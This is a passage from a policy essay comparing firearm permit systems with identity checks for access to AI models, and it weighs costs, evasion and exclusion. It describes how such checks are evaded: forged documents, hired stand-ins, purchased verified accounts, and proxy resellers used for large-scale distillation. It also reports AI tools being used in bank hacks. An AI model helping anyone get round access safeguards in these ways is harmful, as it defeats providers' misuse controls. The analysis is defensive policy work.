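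*B* is 1 in years when a state had universal checks alone, and *P* is 1 in years when it required permits. The state effect removes lasting differences between states such as Maine and Louisiana, and the year effect removes national rises and falls. The estimates therefore compare the change in homicide after a state adopted a law with the change elsewhere. The controls include poverty, unemployment, other crime, imprisonment and three other gun laws.

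| Law | Change in firearm homicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Universal checks alone | +3.7% | −5.3% to +13.6% |
| Permit for every firearm | −18.3% | −32.0% to −1.9% |

Permit laws had no clear association with homicides committed without a gun. That supports the result, because a general fall in violence would have reduced those killings too.

Adopting a permit law was associated with an 18.3% reduction in firearm homicide. Tufts University School of Medicine, where Siegel works, mistakenly announced that firearm homicide was 18% lower in permit states than in states with checks alone. Dividing one estimate by the other (0.817 ÷ 1.037) shows that it was about 21% lower, with wide uncertainty.

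The study has two weaknesses more serious than this slip. First, in about half the permit states, firearm homicide was already changing at a moderately different rate from elsewhere before the law began, so other states are an imperfect guide to what would have happened without it. Siegel accepts that falling homicide might make a state more likely to adopt permits, and says he can't establish cause. Second, the groups overlap, because he counts New York and Maryland, whose permits cover only handguns, as having checks alone. If handgun permits save lives, this makes the difference between the groups look smaller.

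Other studies have similar results, though the size of the effect varies widely. Siegel cites research on urban counties by Crifasi and colleagues, which associated permits with 11% less firearm homicide and checks alone with 10% more. McCourt and colleagues associated permit laws in Connecticut and Missouri with less firearm homicide, but found no such association for checks at the sale in Maryland and Pennsylvania. Another study evaluated California's comprehensive checks together with its ban on guns for people convicted of violent misdemeanours, and found no significant reduction in firearm homicide.

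Missouri is especially useful because it repealed its permit law. The Missouri studies associate the law with lower homicide rates. This suggests that the link doesn't arise simply because safer states tend to adopt permits, since a repeal shouldn't make homicide rise in that case.

The largest estimate comes from Connecticut, which introduced its permit law in 1995. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review, reports that researchers associated the law with a 40% reduction in firearm homicide, using data from 39 states from 1984 to 2005. They used the *synthetic control* method, which compares a state with a weighted average of other states, chosen to resemble it before its law changed. When they compared Connecticut with the other states without weighting them, the reduction was smaller. Because the estimate depends this much on the choice of comparison, it shouldn't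 be taken as the likely effect elsewhere.

### RAND's more cautious view

The broadest assessment is *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review by the US research organisation RAND. The fifth and latest edition draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. When RAND (2026) announced this edition in January, it reported "increased confidence" that permit laws "may reduce" total and firearm homicides. This is an advance on RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), which reported only limited evidence that licensing reduces suicides. But "may reduce" is a much weaker claim than a figure of 18% or 40%.

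RAND has also judged checks at the sale more favourably than Siegel does. Its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported moderate evidence, its second-highest rating, that checks on private sales reduce total homicides. An earlier study led by Siegel also associated universal checks with a 15% lower homicide rate (Boston University, 2019). He now says that researchers seldom separated checks at the sale from checks during a permit application, so some of the benefit they credited to universal checks may have come from permits. His new result doesn't rule out a benefit from checks alone, since his interval for total homicide runs from a 6.9% fall to a 10.4% rise.

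Gun-rights supporters distrust RAND's review because of who pays for it. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, Williams calls its funders, Laura and John Arnold, anti-gun. RAND discloses that their foundation supports the project. The funding is a reason to look at the underlying studies, but it doesn't explain why RAND's conclusion is more cautious than the conclusions of many of those studies.

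### What else a permit changes

Requiring a permit usually changes more than when the check happens. Applicants typically have to appear at a police agency, and Siegel suggests that this contact may matter. It could discourage someone who would readily fill in a form at a shop. Agencies that also take fingerprints can avoid the mistaken matches that cause many successful appeals.

Permit agencies also search state records, where stalking, restraining orders and violent misdemeanours are easier to find than in federal records. But an agency could search the same state records during a sale. Davis and colleagues report that state-law prohibitions accounted for 28% of denials by state agencies in 2021 and 8% of denials by the FBI. Those state agencies handled far more instant checks than purchase permits, so the difference probably depends more on who runs the check than on when it happens.

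State agencies denied 4.4% of applications for purchase permits in 2021 and 1.7% of instant checks, but Illinois accounts for the difference. It denied 9.2% of its permit applications and issued about three-quarters of all the permit denials in that comparison. Without Illinois, the permit rate is also 1.7%. These rates don't show that permit offices generally catch more of the barred people who apply, and they don't measure how many barred people never apply.

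Delay is a more serious rival explanation. Massachusetts allows up to 40 days to issue a licence, Connecticut up to 90 days for a handgun and New York up to 180. Someone who applies for a licence in a rage may have calmed down by the time it is issued. In 2020 RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides, which was stronger than its evidence for permits at the time. Siegel's controls don't include waiting periods, so his estimate for permits may include some of their effect. A state could get that part of the benefit without permits by making every buyer wait a week.

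A permit may also make **straw purchases** harder. In a straw purchase, a person with a clean record buys a gun for someone who would fail the check. An instant check can't detect this because the buyer is eligible. WFAE's *A look at the efficacy and alleged racial bias* (2023), a local radio report from North Carolina, describes a woman with no disqualifying record who applied to the New Hanover County sheriff for a pistol permit. The sheriff's office refused her because she lived with a man who had a felony record and whom police had listed as a gang member. A spokesman gave this as an example of a purchase that a national check would miss.

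Licences may also make private sales easier to police. A seller who doesn't know the buyer can ask to see a licence, whereas a check at the sale requires both of them to involve an agency when nobody would notice if they didn't. Illinois also requires private sellers to confirm with the state police that the buyer's licence is still valid.

None of the homicide studies separates these explanations, so the evidence favours permit systems as a whole. There is much less evidence about whether doing the same check earlier would save lives.

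### Permits that go stale

In 28 states, at least one kind of permit lets its holder buy from a dealer without a new federal check, according to The Shooting Wire (2026). This is convenient for regular buyers, but someone who commits a violent crime a year after getting a permit may still be able to buy a gun if the state is slow to revoke the permit.

Illinois, New Jersey and Connecticut ran both permits and instant checks in 2021:

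| State | Permit applications denied | Checks at the sale denied |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 30,793 of 334,784 (9.2%) | 3,337 of 494,798 (0.7%) |
| New Jersey | 2,875 of 321,790 (0.9%) | 421 of 216,280 (0.2%) |
| Connecticut | 57 of 47,231 (0.1%) | 7 of 169,766 (0.004%) |

Low denial rates at the sale are what one would expect if the permit had already removed most ineligible buyers. Even so, the check at the sale stopped 3,337 transactions in Illinois, though it caught almost nobody in Connecticut. The value of this second check seems to depend on how well a state keeps its permits up to date, and Illinois also requires its police to keep checking whether licence holders remain eligible.

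### Sheriffs and "moral character"

The refusal in New Hanover County may have prevented a crime, but it may also have denied a law-abiding woman a gun because of her boyfriend. She had broken no rule that a national check could have applied, so the decision depended on the sheriff's judgement.

North Carolina's 1919 permit law let sheriffs refuse applicants who lacked "good moral character". The New Hanover County sheriff's office rejected just over 500 of more than 18,000 applications between the start of 2021 and the law's repeal in March 2023. It cited moral character for 61 of them. In neighbouring Brunswick County, moral character was the reason for 29 of 85 rejections. Applicants could appeal to a court, but the New Hanover spokesman didn't know of any recent appeals.

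Cramer (2016), in *North Carolina's Permit to Purchase Law*, describes the law as a relic that legislators adopted for "perhaps racist reasons". Critics said it still had racist effects, citing *Misfire* (Gallo, 2021), a law review article which reported that Black applicants were rejected at nearly three times the rate of White applicants. The John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported repeal, attributes this figure to the sheriff's office in Wake County, one of the state's 100 counties. WFAE notes Gallo's warning that firm conclusions about bias would be "speculative" without the reasons for each denial and data from the other counties. Differences in criminal records or a biased sheriff could each produce some of the gap.

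Evidence from New Jersey addresses that problem better, though it concerns permits to carry a gun rather than buy one. News From The States reports that officials there denied Black applicants for subjective reasons at twice the rate of White applicants. All the applicants had already passed the same screening for a firearm identity card, which makes it harder to blame the gap on criminal records. The researchers recommended that police explain denials in more detail.

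A permit office can also become a bottleneck. Wake County issued 15,465 pistol permits in 2019 and 57,791 in 2020, according to WRAL's *Gun permits soar during pandemic*. Carolina Journal reported that the sheriff had stopped taking applications at one point and resumed only after a court case.

After the repeal, federal background checks in the state rose, and WFAE's *North Carolina gun sales spike after purchase permit law repealed* (2024) took this as a sign of more gun sales. Some of the rise may not reflect more sales, because buyers who used to show a permit instead now needed a check.

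### From guns to AI access

An AI provider may not recognise a dangerous request, whereas a gun dealer always knows when a customer is asking for a gun. A check at the time of the request could therefore fail often in a chatbot, even if it works perfectly in a gun shop. This difference favours advance approval for AI, but only where the provider withholds a whole model from unapproved users instead of relaxing its safeguards for approved ones.

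The gun check is also easier because it determines whether a person belongs to a category that the law bars from having guns, and government records usually show this. No comparable register lists people who shouldn't use AI models, so an attacker with no record would pass a search whether it took place in advance or during a conversation.

The case for a more thorough inquiry does carry over to AI services. Anthropic's Red Team Access, with its client references and background checks on staff, resembles a demanding permit office. A passport and selfie check that unlocks a model after a few minutes is closer to an instant check, even if the user completes it a month in advance. The firearms studies give little reason to expect much from that kind of advance approval.

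Proxy reselling is the AI counterpart of a straw purchase. An AI provider is better able to catch it than a gun dealer, who loses sight of the weapon once the customer leaves. The provider can see later requests, notice that one tester's account has started to behave like fifty people's, and withdraw access the same day. It could therefore keep reviewing its permits, as Illinois does, instead of trusting an approval for five years.

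An AI provider can refuse a request until the identity check is finished, and the Charleston case suggests it should. Letting slow cases through automatically would be unwise, because delayed gun checks include an unusually high share of barred buyers. However, refusing means that an honest analyst may have to wait during an attack. Wake County's experience suggests that waits will be worst when demand jumps, for instance after the release of a much stronger model.

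## How often identity checks are evaded, and at what price

An identity check stops attackers only if they can't get past it, or if getting past it costs more than they are willing to pay. People evade checks in four ways:

- They present a **false identity**, either invented or taken from someone else.
- They hire a **real person** to pass the check for them.
- They buy or steal an **account that somebody else has already verified**.
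- They **relay requests** through an account that somebody else continues to run.

Prices for evading identity checks are fairly easy to find because many sellers advertise openly. Data on how often evasion succeeds is much scarcer, and the best data comes from phone verification and company formation, not from AI services.

### False identities

A phone number is the lightest evidence of identity that most online services ask for, and the user confirms it by typing in a code sent by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, tracked what vendors charge to receive these codes for a buyer, in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according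 to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

The researchers also tried the service themselves. Their attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At 21%, a buyer needs almost five attempts per verified account on average, so if the vendor charges for failures, the real cost could be almost five times the advertised price.

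The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. This suggests that phone registration makes fake accounts more expensive, which is more encouraging than Mexico's crime figures were. But someone who wants a fake Facebook account can use a British number instead of paying the Japanese price. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number to other users, so buyers who want to look local have to pay local prices. An AI service that accepts customers from most of the world is in Facebook's position, so passing its phone check costs only as much as a number from the cheapest country it accepts.

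Forged documents are harder to price. In 2001 the US General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress (now the Government Accountability Office), reported that its undercover agents had used counterfeit driving licences to buy guns from licensed dealers in five states. The background checks found nothing because the identities on the licences were invented. An AI provider that checks its customers' names against a sanctions list has the same weakness if it doesn't detect forged documents first.

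Remote checks inspect a document more closely than a shop assistant does, but NIST's limits still allow automated inspection to accept up to 10% of forgeries. A forger who can try again does better than that. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a forgery has a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once is 27% after three attempts and 41% after five. Real attempts aren't independent, because a bad forgery tends to fail for the same reason each time. Checking the issuing authority's records would also catch many forgeries that look perfect. Even so, Anthropic's policy of allowing several attempts, which is meant for people with blurred photographs, probably helps some forgers too.

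Qian reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) that AI tools can now generate fake documents and imitations of faces that pass remote checks on major platforms, but she doesn't say how often they succeed.

A false identity works about equally well against a signup check and an automated request-time check, since both usually require the same document and selfie. Advance approval is harder to pass with a false identity if a reviewer looks for a year-old business registration or calls a client, because the attacker then has to fake a work history too. If approval requires only a passport and a short description of the work, it adds little protection.

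### People hired to pass the check

Qian also describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people willing to complete a verification in person. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so it isn't clear how common this is. The closest available price is from Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that verifies people by scanning their irises, where scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. Because the check and the product were different, this gives only a rough idea of what it might cost to have someone pass an AI provider's check.

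Better document inspection doesn't help when someone is recruited to pass the check for another person. The passport is genuine, the face matches it and a live person is holding the phone, so the check correctly identifies someone who will never use the account. Straw purchases of guns pose the same problem. An investigator who traces the name will find the recruit, and Qian warns that recruits may also face the consequences if somebody resells their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts.

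A signup check is the easiest to beat by hiring someone to pass it, because the attacker needs the recruit only once, at a time the attacker chooses. A request-time check is harder to beat if the provider has already verified the account and requires the same face again, since the recruit has to be available at short notice, perhaps months later. If the provider has never checked the account, it will accept the recruit's face whenever it first asks, so a late check that happens only once has no such advantage. For advance approval, a recruit who has never worked in security would also need credible evidence of having done so.

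### Verified accounts for sale

DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), an August survey by an internet intelligence company, gives asking prices for ready-made accounts. One shop charged $2.10 to $40 for email, social media and payment accounts. Another sold Amazon cloud accounts for $30, $45 or $70. A Chinese-language wholesaler advertised TikTok accounts at about $3.20 each and described some of its stock as real-name verified. A Vietnamese-language shop offered ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok accounts. Some of these sellers may take the money and deliver nothing.

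Older accounts cost more because they attract less suspicion. One seller asked $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one. Account farmers therefore leave accounts unused for months before selling them.

Buying an account defeats any check that its original owner completed before the sale, whether at signup or for advance approval. The sale of an approved account is more worrying because that account can do more. Requiring a hardware key doesn't prevent the sale, because the seller can include the key. A check at the time of a risky request works best against bought accounts, if it compares a new selfie with the face from the original check. If it accepts any valid document, the buyer can hire someone to supply one.

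### Requests relayed through someone else's account

Someone who uses a proxy reseller needs no account at the AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using such services to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, to train their own models. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily produce. The proxy network also mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

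Anthropic published this in February, two months before it began asking users for passports. The 24,000 accounts therefore show how easily people evaded its earlier controls, but not how many would have passed a document check. People most often exploited accounts for education, security research and startups. All three give applicants better terms because of who they say they are, so advance approval can also be a weak point if nobody checks the claim properly. Anthropic says it has since strengthened verification for all three.

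In May, after the passport checks had started, Qian found that resellers in China usually sold access to Claude at 70% to 90% below Anthropic's list price. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports a more recent finding by the security company Okta, of a reseller that charged 85% to 95% below the official price.

People who use these services pay less than honest customers. Resellers can charge less partly because they pool accounts that come with free credits and split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers. Some of the pooled accounts may also be paid for with stolen credit cards. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from collecting customers' conversations, which other companies can use to train models, but she couldn't verify how widely this happens.

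Resellers may be able to charge low prices because they avoid the passport check, so the prices aren't evidence that the check is cheap to beat. Anthropic asks only some users for a passport, so a reseller with thousands of accounts could abandon any that are asked for one and keep using the rest. The reseller in Okta's findings used free credits from Amazon's cloud service, and so may have avoided Anthropic's check altogether. This is an argument for requiring a passport for every account at signup, because resellers could no longer dodge the check by discarding accounts, and their prices would probably rise.

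#### What the buyer gets

Buyers often don't get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 proxy services used in 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. They requested eight models from each service and asked questions that different models tend to answer in recognisably different ways. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers didn't match the advertised model. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged honest services only 3% of the time, so errors probably explain few of the mismatches.

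Some of the substitutes were much weaker than the models advertised. Two services that claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of a small Chinese model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of questions right on a medical exam when the researchers used it directly, but only about 37% through the proxies. In a few cases the substitute appeared to be a newer or larger model than the one advertised. The audit didn't include Claude.

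An attacker who needs the strongest model has to trust an operator who can read every request and may substitute a cheaper model, which is mildly reassuring for AI providers. Fifteen of the 17 services had no transparent operator, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. A careful plotter might decide that using such a service is too risky. But hackers can usually tell whether an exploit works, so an operator could fool them with a cheaper model only for a while.

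Relaying customers' requests through a reseller's account defeats a signup check completely, because the provider has verified the reseller, or whoever supplied the reseller's accounts, and not the customer. It usually defeats a request-time check too, since the reseller can either complete the check or drop the account. Advance approval is the hardest to evade this way, because a reseller would first have to get an approved account, which is scarce and valuable, and then rent it to strangers whose requests might get it banned.

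### Shell companies and banks

Sometimes the organisation responsible for an identity check never carries it out, so nobody needs to evade it. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured this among firms that set up shell companies, which have no real business but can hold a bank account and hide its owner. International standards require these firms to identify the owner.

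For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. Each email asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and some of the wording, so that some customers looked much riskier than others. They judged replies mainly by whether the firm demanded government-issued photo identification. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any.

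*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that offering to pay a premium reduced firms' compliance, while mentioning international law had no significant effect. Firms replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but those that did reply were also less likely to follow the rules. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues) found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less often than those in developing countries.

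The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with a larger pool of firms. Governments had introduced stricter rules in the meantime, but the initial results in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) show no improvement and possibly a decline in performance. The researchers also found that offshore financial centres, which had tightened their ownership laws, had done better than other countries in the first round, so rules may make some difference where governments enforce them.

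In a second experiment, reported in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for corporate accounts. Some companies suggested a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, some suggested tax evasion, and others looked harmless. Banks are supposed to examine riskier customers more closely, but after more than 12,000 emails, the researchers concluded that the banks barely distinguished between the companies, if at all. The banks also didn't respond much to the amount of money on offer. The researchers suggest that the banks may simply have been following routine.

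Both experiments measured replies to emails, so a firm that replied carelessly might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. An AI provider can automate the request for identification, so it doesn't depend on staff remembering to ask. The bank experiment is more relevant to advance approval, which relies on reviewers to notice that one applicant is riskier than another. Banks had a legal duty to do this and hardly did. A provider whose reviewers process thousands of applications could fail in the same way, especially if each approval brings in revenue. The shell company results are also a reason not to rely heavily on a business registration, since a company may be registered without anyone having established who owns it.

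### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used AI tools to breach at least seven South Korean financial institutions, exposing the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Investigators found a suspect within days without relying on identity checks of AI users, which makes the case a useful test of whether such checks would help.

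The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to one internet address. The server there was running ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI to test systems for weaknesses, and the attacker had left a folder on it open to anyone. A document in that folder led to a second server, where more open folders held records of Claude Code sessions. In one session, the user had entered personal details, including a location in China's Guangdong province.

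The suspect in the South Korean bank hacks may be a 26-year-old living in China (The Straits Times, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, 2026). CrowdStrike can't confirm the link (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026).

A signup check would probably not have identified the attacker. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, which CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached through a proxy reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). A passport check at DeepSeek would then have given it the details of whoever opened the reseller's account. ARTEX is open source, so nobody can make its users register. Some of the Claude Code sessions also ran on other companies' models, so a check at Anthropic might have missed them.

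An identity check triggered by a risky request might have come too late. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find Korean Telegram groups where stolen data is sold. A classifier could reasonably have flagged that request, but by then the attacker already had data to sell.

Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, a personal newsletter, argues that a register of AI users would have done no better than CrowdStrike because the attacker "was hiding behind nothing at all". If the attacker used a reseller, that reason isn't quite right, but her conclusion is stronger, because the reseller would have kept the attacker's name off DeepSeek's register.

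Identification could still have helped confirm the suspect. If the attacker had verified an account directly and used it for one of these sessions, the provider could have compared the name on file with the details in the prompt. The provider would have needed to keep the records and cooperate with the investigators.

One careless attacker who left folders open is also weak evidence about careful attackers. Anthropic traced some of the accounts in its February report to individual researchers by matching technical details of their requests with public profiles, also without needing a passport. Cases like these become public because the tracing worked. A verified name would be most useful when tracing fails, but the attackers in those cases are also the most likely to have used someone else's name.

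### What a check adds to an attacker's costs

How much the price matters depends on how many accounts an attacker needs. In Redwood Research's example, a biological weapons project would lose about five accounts over 100 queries, while the proxy network Anthropic found had 20,000 accounts. The table applies prices from Cambridge's index and the Worldcoin market to both cases. It uses the price of an iris scan as a stand-in for the price of hiring someone to pass a document and selfie check, which may be considerably higher.

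| Check | Price per account | 5 accounts | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message, UK number | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2,000 |
| Text message, US number | $0.26 | $1.30 | $5,200 |
| Text message, Japanese number | $4.93 | $24.65 | $98,600 |
| Iris scan from a recruit | Up to $30 | Up to $150 | Up to $600,000 |

Even if hiring someone cost ten times as much, the weapons project would spend only $1,500 on identities, a small sum for anyone who can equip a laboratory. The proxy network would have to spend $6 million. Identity checks therefore put much more financial pressure on people who need thousands of accounts than on those who need a few, although the second group includes the attackers providers fear most.

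The cost of buying identities would put the most pressure on resellers who rely on free credits. Qian mentions a $5 credit for new Anthropic accounts, which wouldn't justify paying $30 for an identity. Companies that copy a rival's model are harder to deter. At $30 each, identities for 24,000 accounts would cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges, which an AI company could probably afford.

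A check can also deter people for reasons other than price. Casual misusers, whom South Korea's real-name rule seemed to affect most, are unlikely to look for a stranger to pass a face scan for them. Buying an identity also means trusting a criminal, who might keep the money, blackmail the buyer or talk to the police. The advertised prices don't include that risk, which is much more serious for somebody planning an attack than for a programmer looking for a discount.

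A signup check adds the cost of evasion to every account in a reseller's pool, whereas a request-time check adds it only to the accounts that the provider flags. The price of an account with advance approval is unknown. DomainTools lists none among the accounts for sale, which could mean that they are scarce or that sellers don't advertise them on public websites.

Neither Anthropic nor Qian gives an evasion rate for AI identity checks. A provider couldn't calculate one from its own records, which miss people who evaded the check and those who gave up before trying. A provider with a reliable figure might be reluctant to publish it, since a high rate would encourage more attempts.

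An independent auditor could measure the evasion rate as Findley and colleagues did, by sending in testers whose identities are known to be false. With the provider's permission, the testers could try forged documents, hired stand-ins and purchased accounts, and the auditor could count how many got through. The auditor would need to report a separate rate for each method and supplier, since even text-message codes worked far more often from one vendor than from another.

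## Who is shut out and who is exposed

An attacker may be able to bypass an identity check for $30, while an honest person without a passport can't get past the upload page. A service can lose three kinds of legitimate users to a check: people who have no acceptable document, people who have one but fail anyway, and people who could pass but don't want to identify themselves. Better software would reduce wrongful rejections, but it wouldn't help people who have no document or object to showing one.

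### People without documents

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. In 2017 the figure was just over a billion. Over half are children whose births nobody registered, and AI services often bar or restrict children anyway, so the relevant group is at most about 400 million adults. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only about 80% of adults have identification, and in nine countries there the share is below 70%. In Niger, men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have it.

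Many adults without identification would struggle to reach an AI service even if it never asked for a document. About 41% of adults in this group say they can't buy a SIM card, so a service that confirms phone numbers may exclude them before it asks for identification.

In the United States, how many people an identity check shuts out depends on which documents the service accepts. Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer (2024), in *Who Lacks ID in America Today?*, surveyed 2,386 adult citizens in autumn 2023 and estimated that 2.6 million, just over 1%, had no government photo identification. Nearly 21 million, or just under 9%, had no current driving licence. A service that accepts passports and state identity cards, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, shuts out far fewer people than one that accepts only licences. The survey left out non-citizens, whose documents are more varied.

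People without a licence are also poorer than average and more likely to have a disability. About 23% of people with incomes under $30,000 lack a licence, as do 20% of people with a disability, compared with 6% of people without a disability. The share is 18% among Black citizens, 15% among Hispanic citizens and 5% among White citizens. Another 28.6 million people have a current licence with an outdated name or address, nearly always the address. Their photographs would still match, but a provider that checked their details against outside records, as NIST recommends, might turn some of them away.

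Asking everyone for identification can shut people out of an ordinary service such as banking. In 2023 about 5.6 million US households, or 4.2%, had no bank account, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Tracking Banking Access Using the Bank On National Data Hub* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of almost 30,000 households by the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. Of the households without an account, 13.0% gave a lack of the required identification as a reason, according to the survey table in *The Unbanked and Underbanked Population*, a page by the financial company Self. That is about 730,000 households.

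Only 5.1% of US households without a bank account gave missing documents as their main reason, while over four times as many gave the minimum balance. Privacy was the main reason for another 5.1%, so by this measure it keeps about as many households out of banks as missing documents do. In all, 33.9% mentioned privacy as a reason.

### People whom the check wrongly rejects

The best public measurement of wrongful rejection comes from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), a study with the US General Services Administration. It analysed results from 3,991 people across the country. Each person used their own phone to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and did this for five commercial products in random order. Participants did not learn whether they had passed. The researchers reviewed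 every attempt by hand to exclude fraud, so nearly all the rejections were mistakes.

The products appear under code names:

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
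| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

Even the best product rejected one genuine person in ten, which is about what NIST's limits would allow. If document inspection wrongly rejects 10% of genuine documents, face comparison wrongly rejects 1% of the right people, and the errors are independent, then about 11% of genuine people fail (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), not counting errors in the live-person test.

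The margin is how far a group's rejection rate could plausibly differ from the product's overall rate by chance. Only Dingo rejected Black and darker-skinned people at a rate outside it. But this is weak evidence that the other products are fair, because the margins are wide. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group and 14% of people overall without failing the test. Only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin, and three of the other products had rejection rates close to the upper limit for that group. Hedgehog's errors fell about equally on everyone, but it rejected half of its users.

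The true failure rate could be higher than these figures because Fatima and colleagues left out people who gave up partway through, who were probably less comfortable with the technology. It could also be lower, because participants who took a blurred photograph never found out and so couldn't correct it. The study didn't compare people with and without disabilities. Retrying doesn't help when a scratched licence or a poor camera spoils every attempt, and not all services allow several attempts, so more genuine users will be locked out than the roughly 0.1% expected after three attempts with Marmot if each failure were independent.

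The US Department of Homeland Security has tested the steps of identity verification separately. In 2025 it tried seven document inspection systems on licences from Maryland and California. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of them rejected too many genuine documents to meet the department's threshold. Across all seven, the rejection rate for genuine documents ranged from 0.6% to more than 97%. The system with the lowest rate also accepted 13.8% of forgeries, so it rejected few genuine documents partly because it was lenient.

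Matching a selfie to a document is a more mature technology. The Department of Homeland Security tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers with three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all its thresholds. But three wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine matches, and a couple had more trouble extracting the document photo for some demographic groups than for others, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

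Live-person tests that ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, are harder on older people. In an earlier round of testing, they rejected 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Systems that only analyse the image were easier to use, and the median one made no errors with genuine users. In 2025, eight of 12 such systems stayed within the limit for rejecting genuine users, but only one stopped enough attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

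A provider choosing a vendor therefore has some control over who bears the errors. A stricter product keeps out more forgers but also shuts out more honest people. Vendors differ so much, though, that the provider may find a product that does better on both counts.

### People who decline

The best evidence on refusal comes from US laws that require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 US internet users to compare states that passed such laws with states that hadn't yet. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the law and carried on as before. Of the other 50 hours:

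- 30 continued through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else;
- 10 moved to the sites that ignored the law;
- 10 disappeared from adult sites altogether.

These figures don't isolate people's unwillingness to show identification. Pornhub, the largest site, responded to most of the laws by blocking whole states, so its users there never had the option of verifying their age. The study measures what people do when they lose a service and have close substitutes. The panel also contained only adults and didn't record private browsing.

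Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found the same pattern in Google searches. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest complying site were 51% lower than in a weighted comparison group of other states. Searches for a large site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. Each percentage is measured from a different baseline, so together they can't show what fraction of users switched to the noncomplying site or a VPN.

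The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, claims that fewer than 2% of French consumers were willing to verify their age for an adult site, even under a "double anonymous" system (*The Real Effect of State Age Verification Laws*). In its *Appendix* on age-verification data, it puts compliance below 20% even with easier methods, such as a credit card or an age estimate from a face. The association fights age-verification laws, so it has an interest in reporting high refusal. People also have an unusually strong reason to keep pornography separate from their names, so refusal would probably be much lower for a chatbot that someone uses for spreadsheets.

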